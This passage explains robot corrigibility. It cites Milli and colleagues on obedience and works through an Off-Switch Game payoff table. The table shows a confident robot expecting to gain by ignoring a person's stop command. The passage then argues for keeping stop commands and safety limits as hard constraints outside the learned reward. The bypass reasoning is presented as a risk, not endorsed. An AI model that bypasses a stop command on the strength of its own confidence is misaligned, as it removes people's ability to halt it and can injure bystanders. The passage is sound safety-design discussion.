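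Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but should favor obedience while their models are unreliable. A robot can often both obey and infer, by yielding to a push immediately and using it as evidence when planning the next motion. The owner keeps control of the present motion and can catch a mistaken inference before the robot acts on it again.

Stop commands need stronger protection. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off or let a person decide. The robot treats a press of the off switch as evidence that its plan was bad, so it has a reason to leave the switch working, provided that the person is not too irrational. Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one costs 2 and switching off is worth 0:

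| Robot's choice | If 70% sure the action is good | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act without letting the person decide | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Let a person decide who never makes mistakes | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Let a person decide who is wrong 20% of the time | 0.44 | 0.74 |

At 70% confidence, the robot should let even the imperfect person decide, but at 95% it expects to do better by ignoring that person. Making deference depend on the robot's own uncertainty is not enough, because a robot whose confidence comes from a false rule will bypass the switch when someone needs to stop it.

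Engineers can avoid this by keeping stop commands and safety limits outside the learned reward:

choose the ξ in S with the highest R(ξ).

The set S contains only trajectories that respect fixed limits, such as a maximum speed near people. A stop command reduces S to a safe stop that engineers planned beforehand. A large penalty in the reward function would be a weaker safeguard, because learned weights can grow until they outweigh it, but they cannot add a forbidden trajectory to S.

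People still have to write these limits, and they can get them wrong. For example, an arm that freezes while holding a hot pan above someone's hand has obeyed a stop command but left the person in danger. But a short list of severe harms is easier to write and test than a complete account of what someone wants.

The limits can also differ from preferences in whose instructions count. Anyone near the robot should be able to stop it, even if only the owner can teach it where to put the coffee. Stopping by mistake usually wastes a few seconds, but a robot that wrongly ignores a stop command can injure someone.
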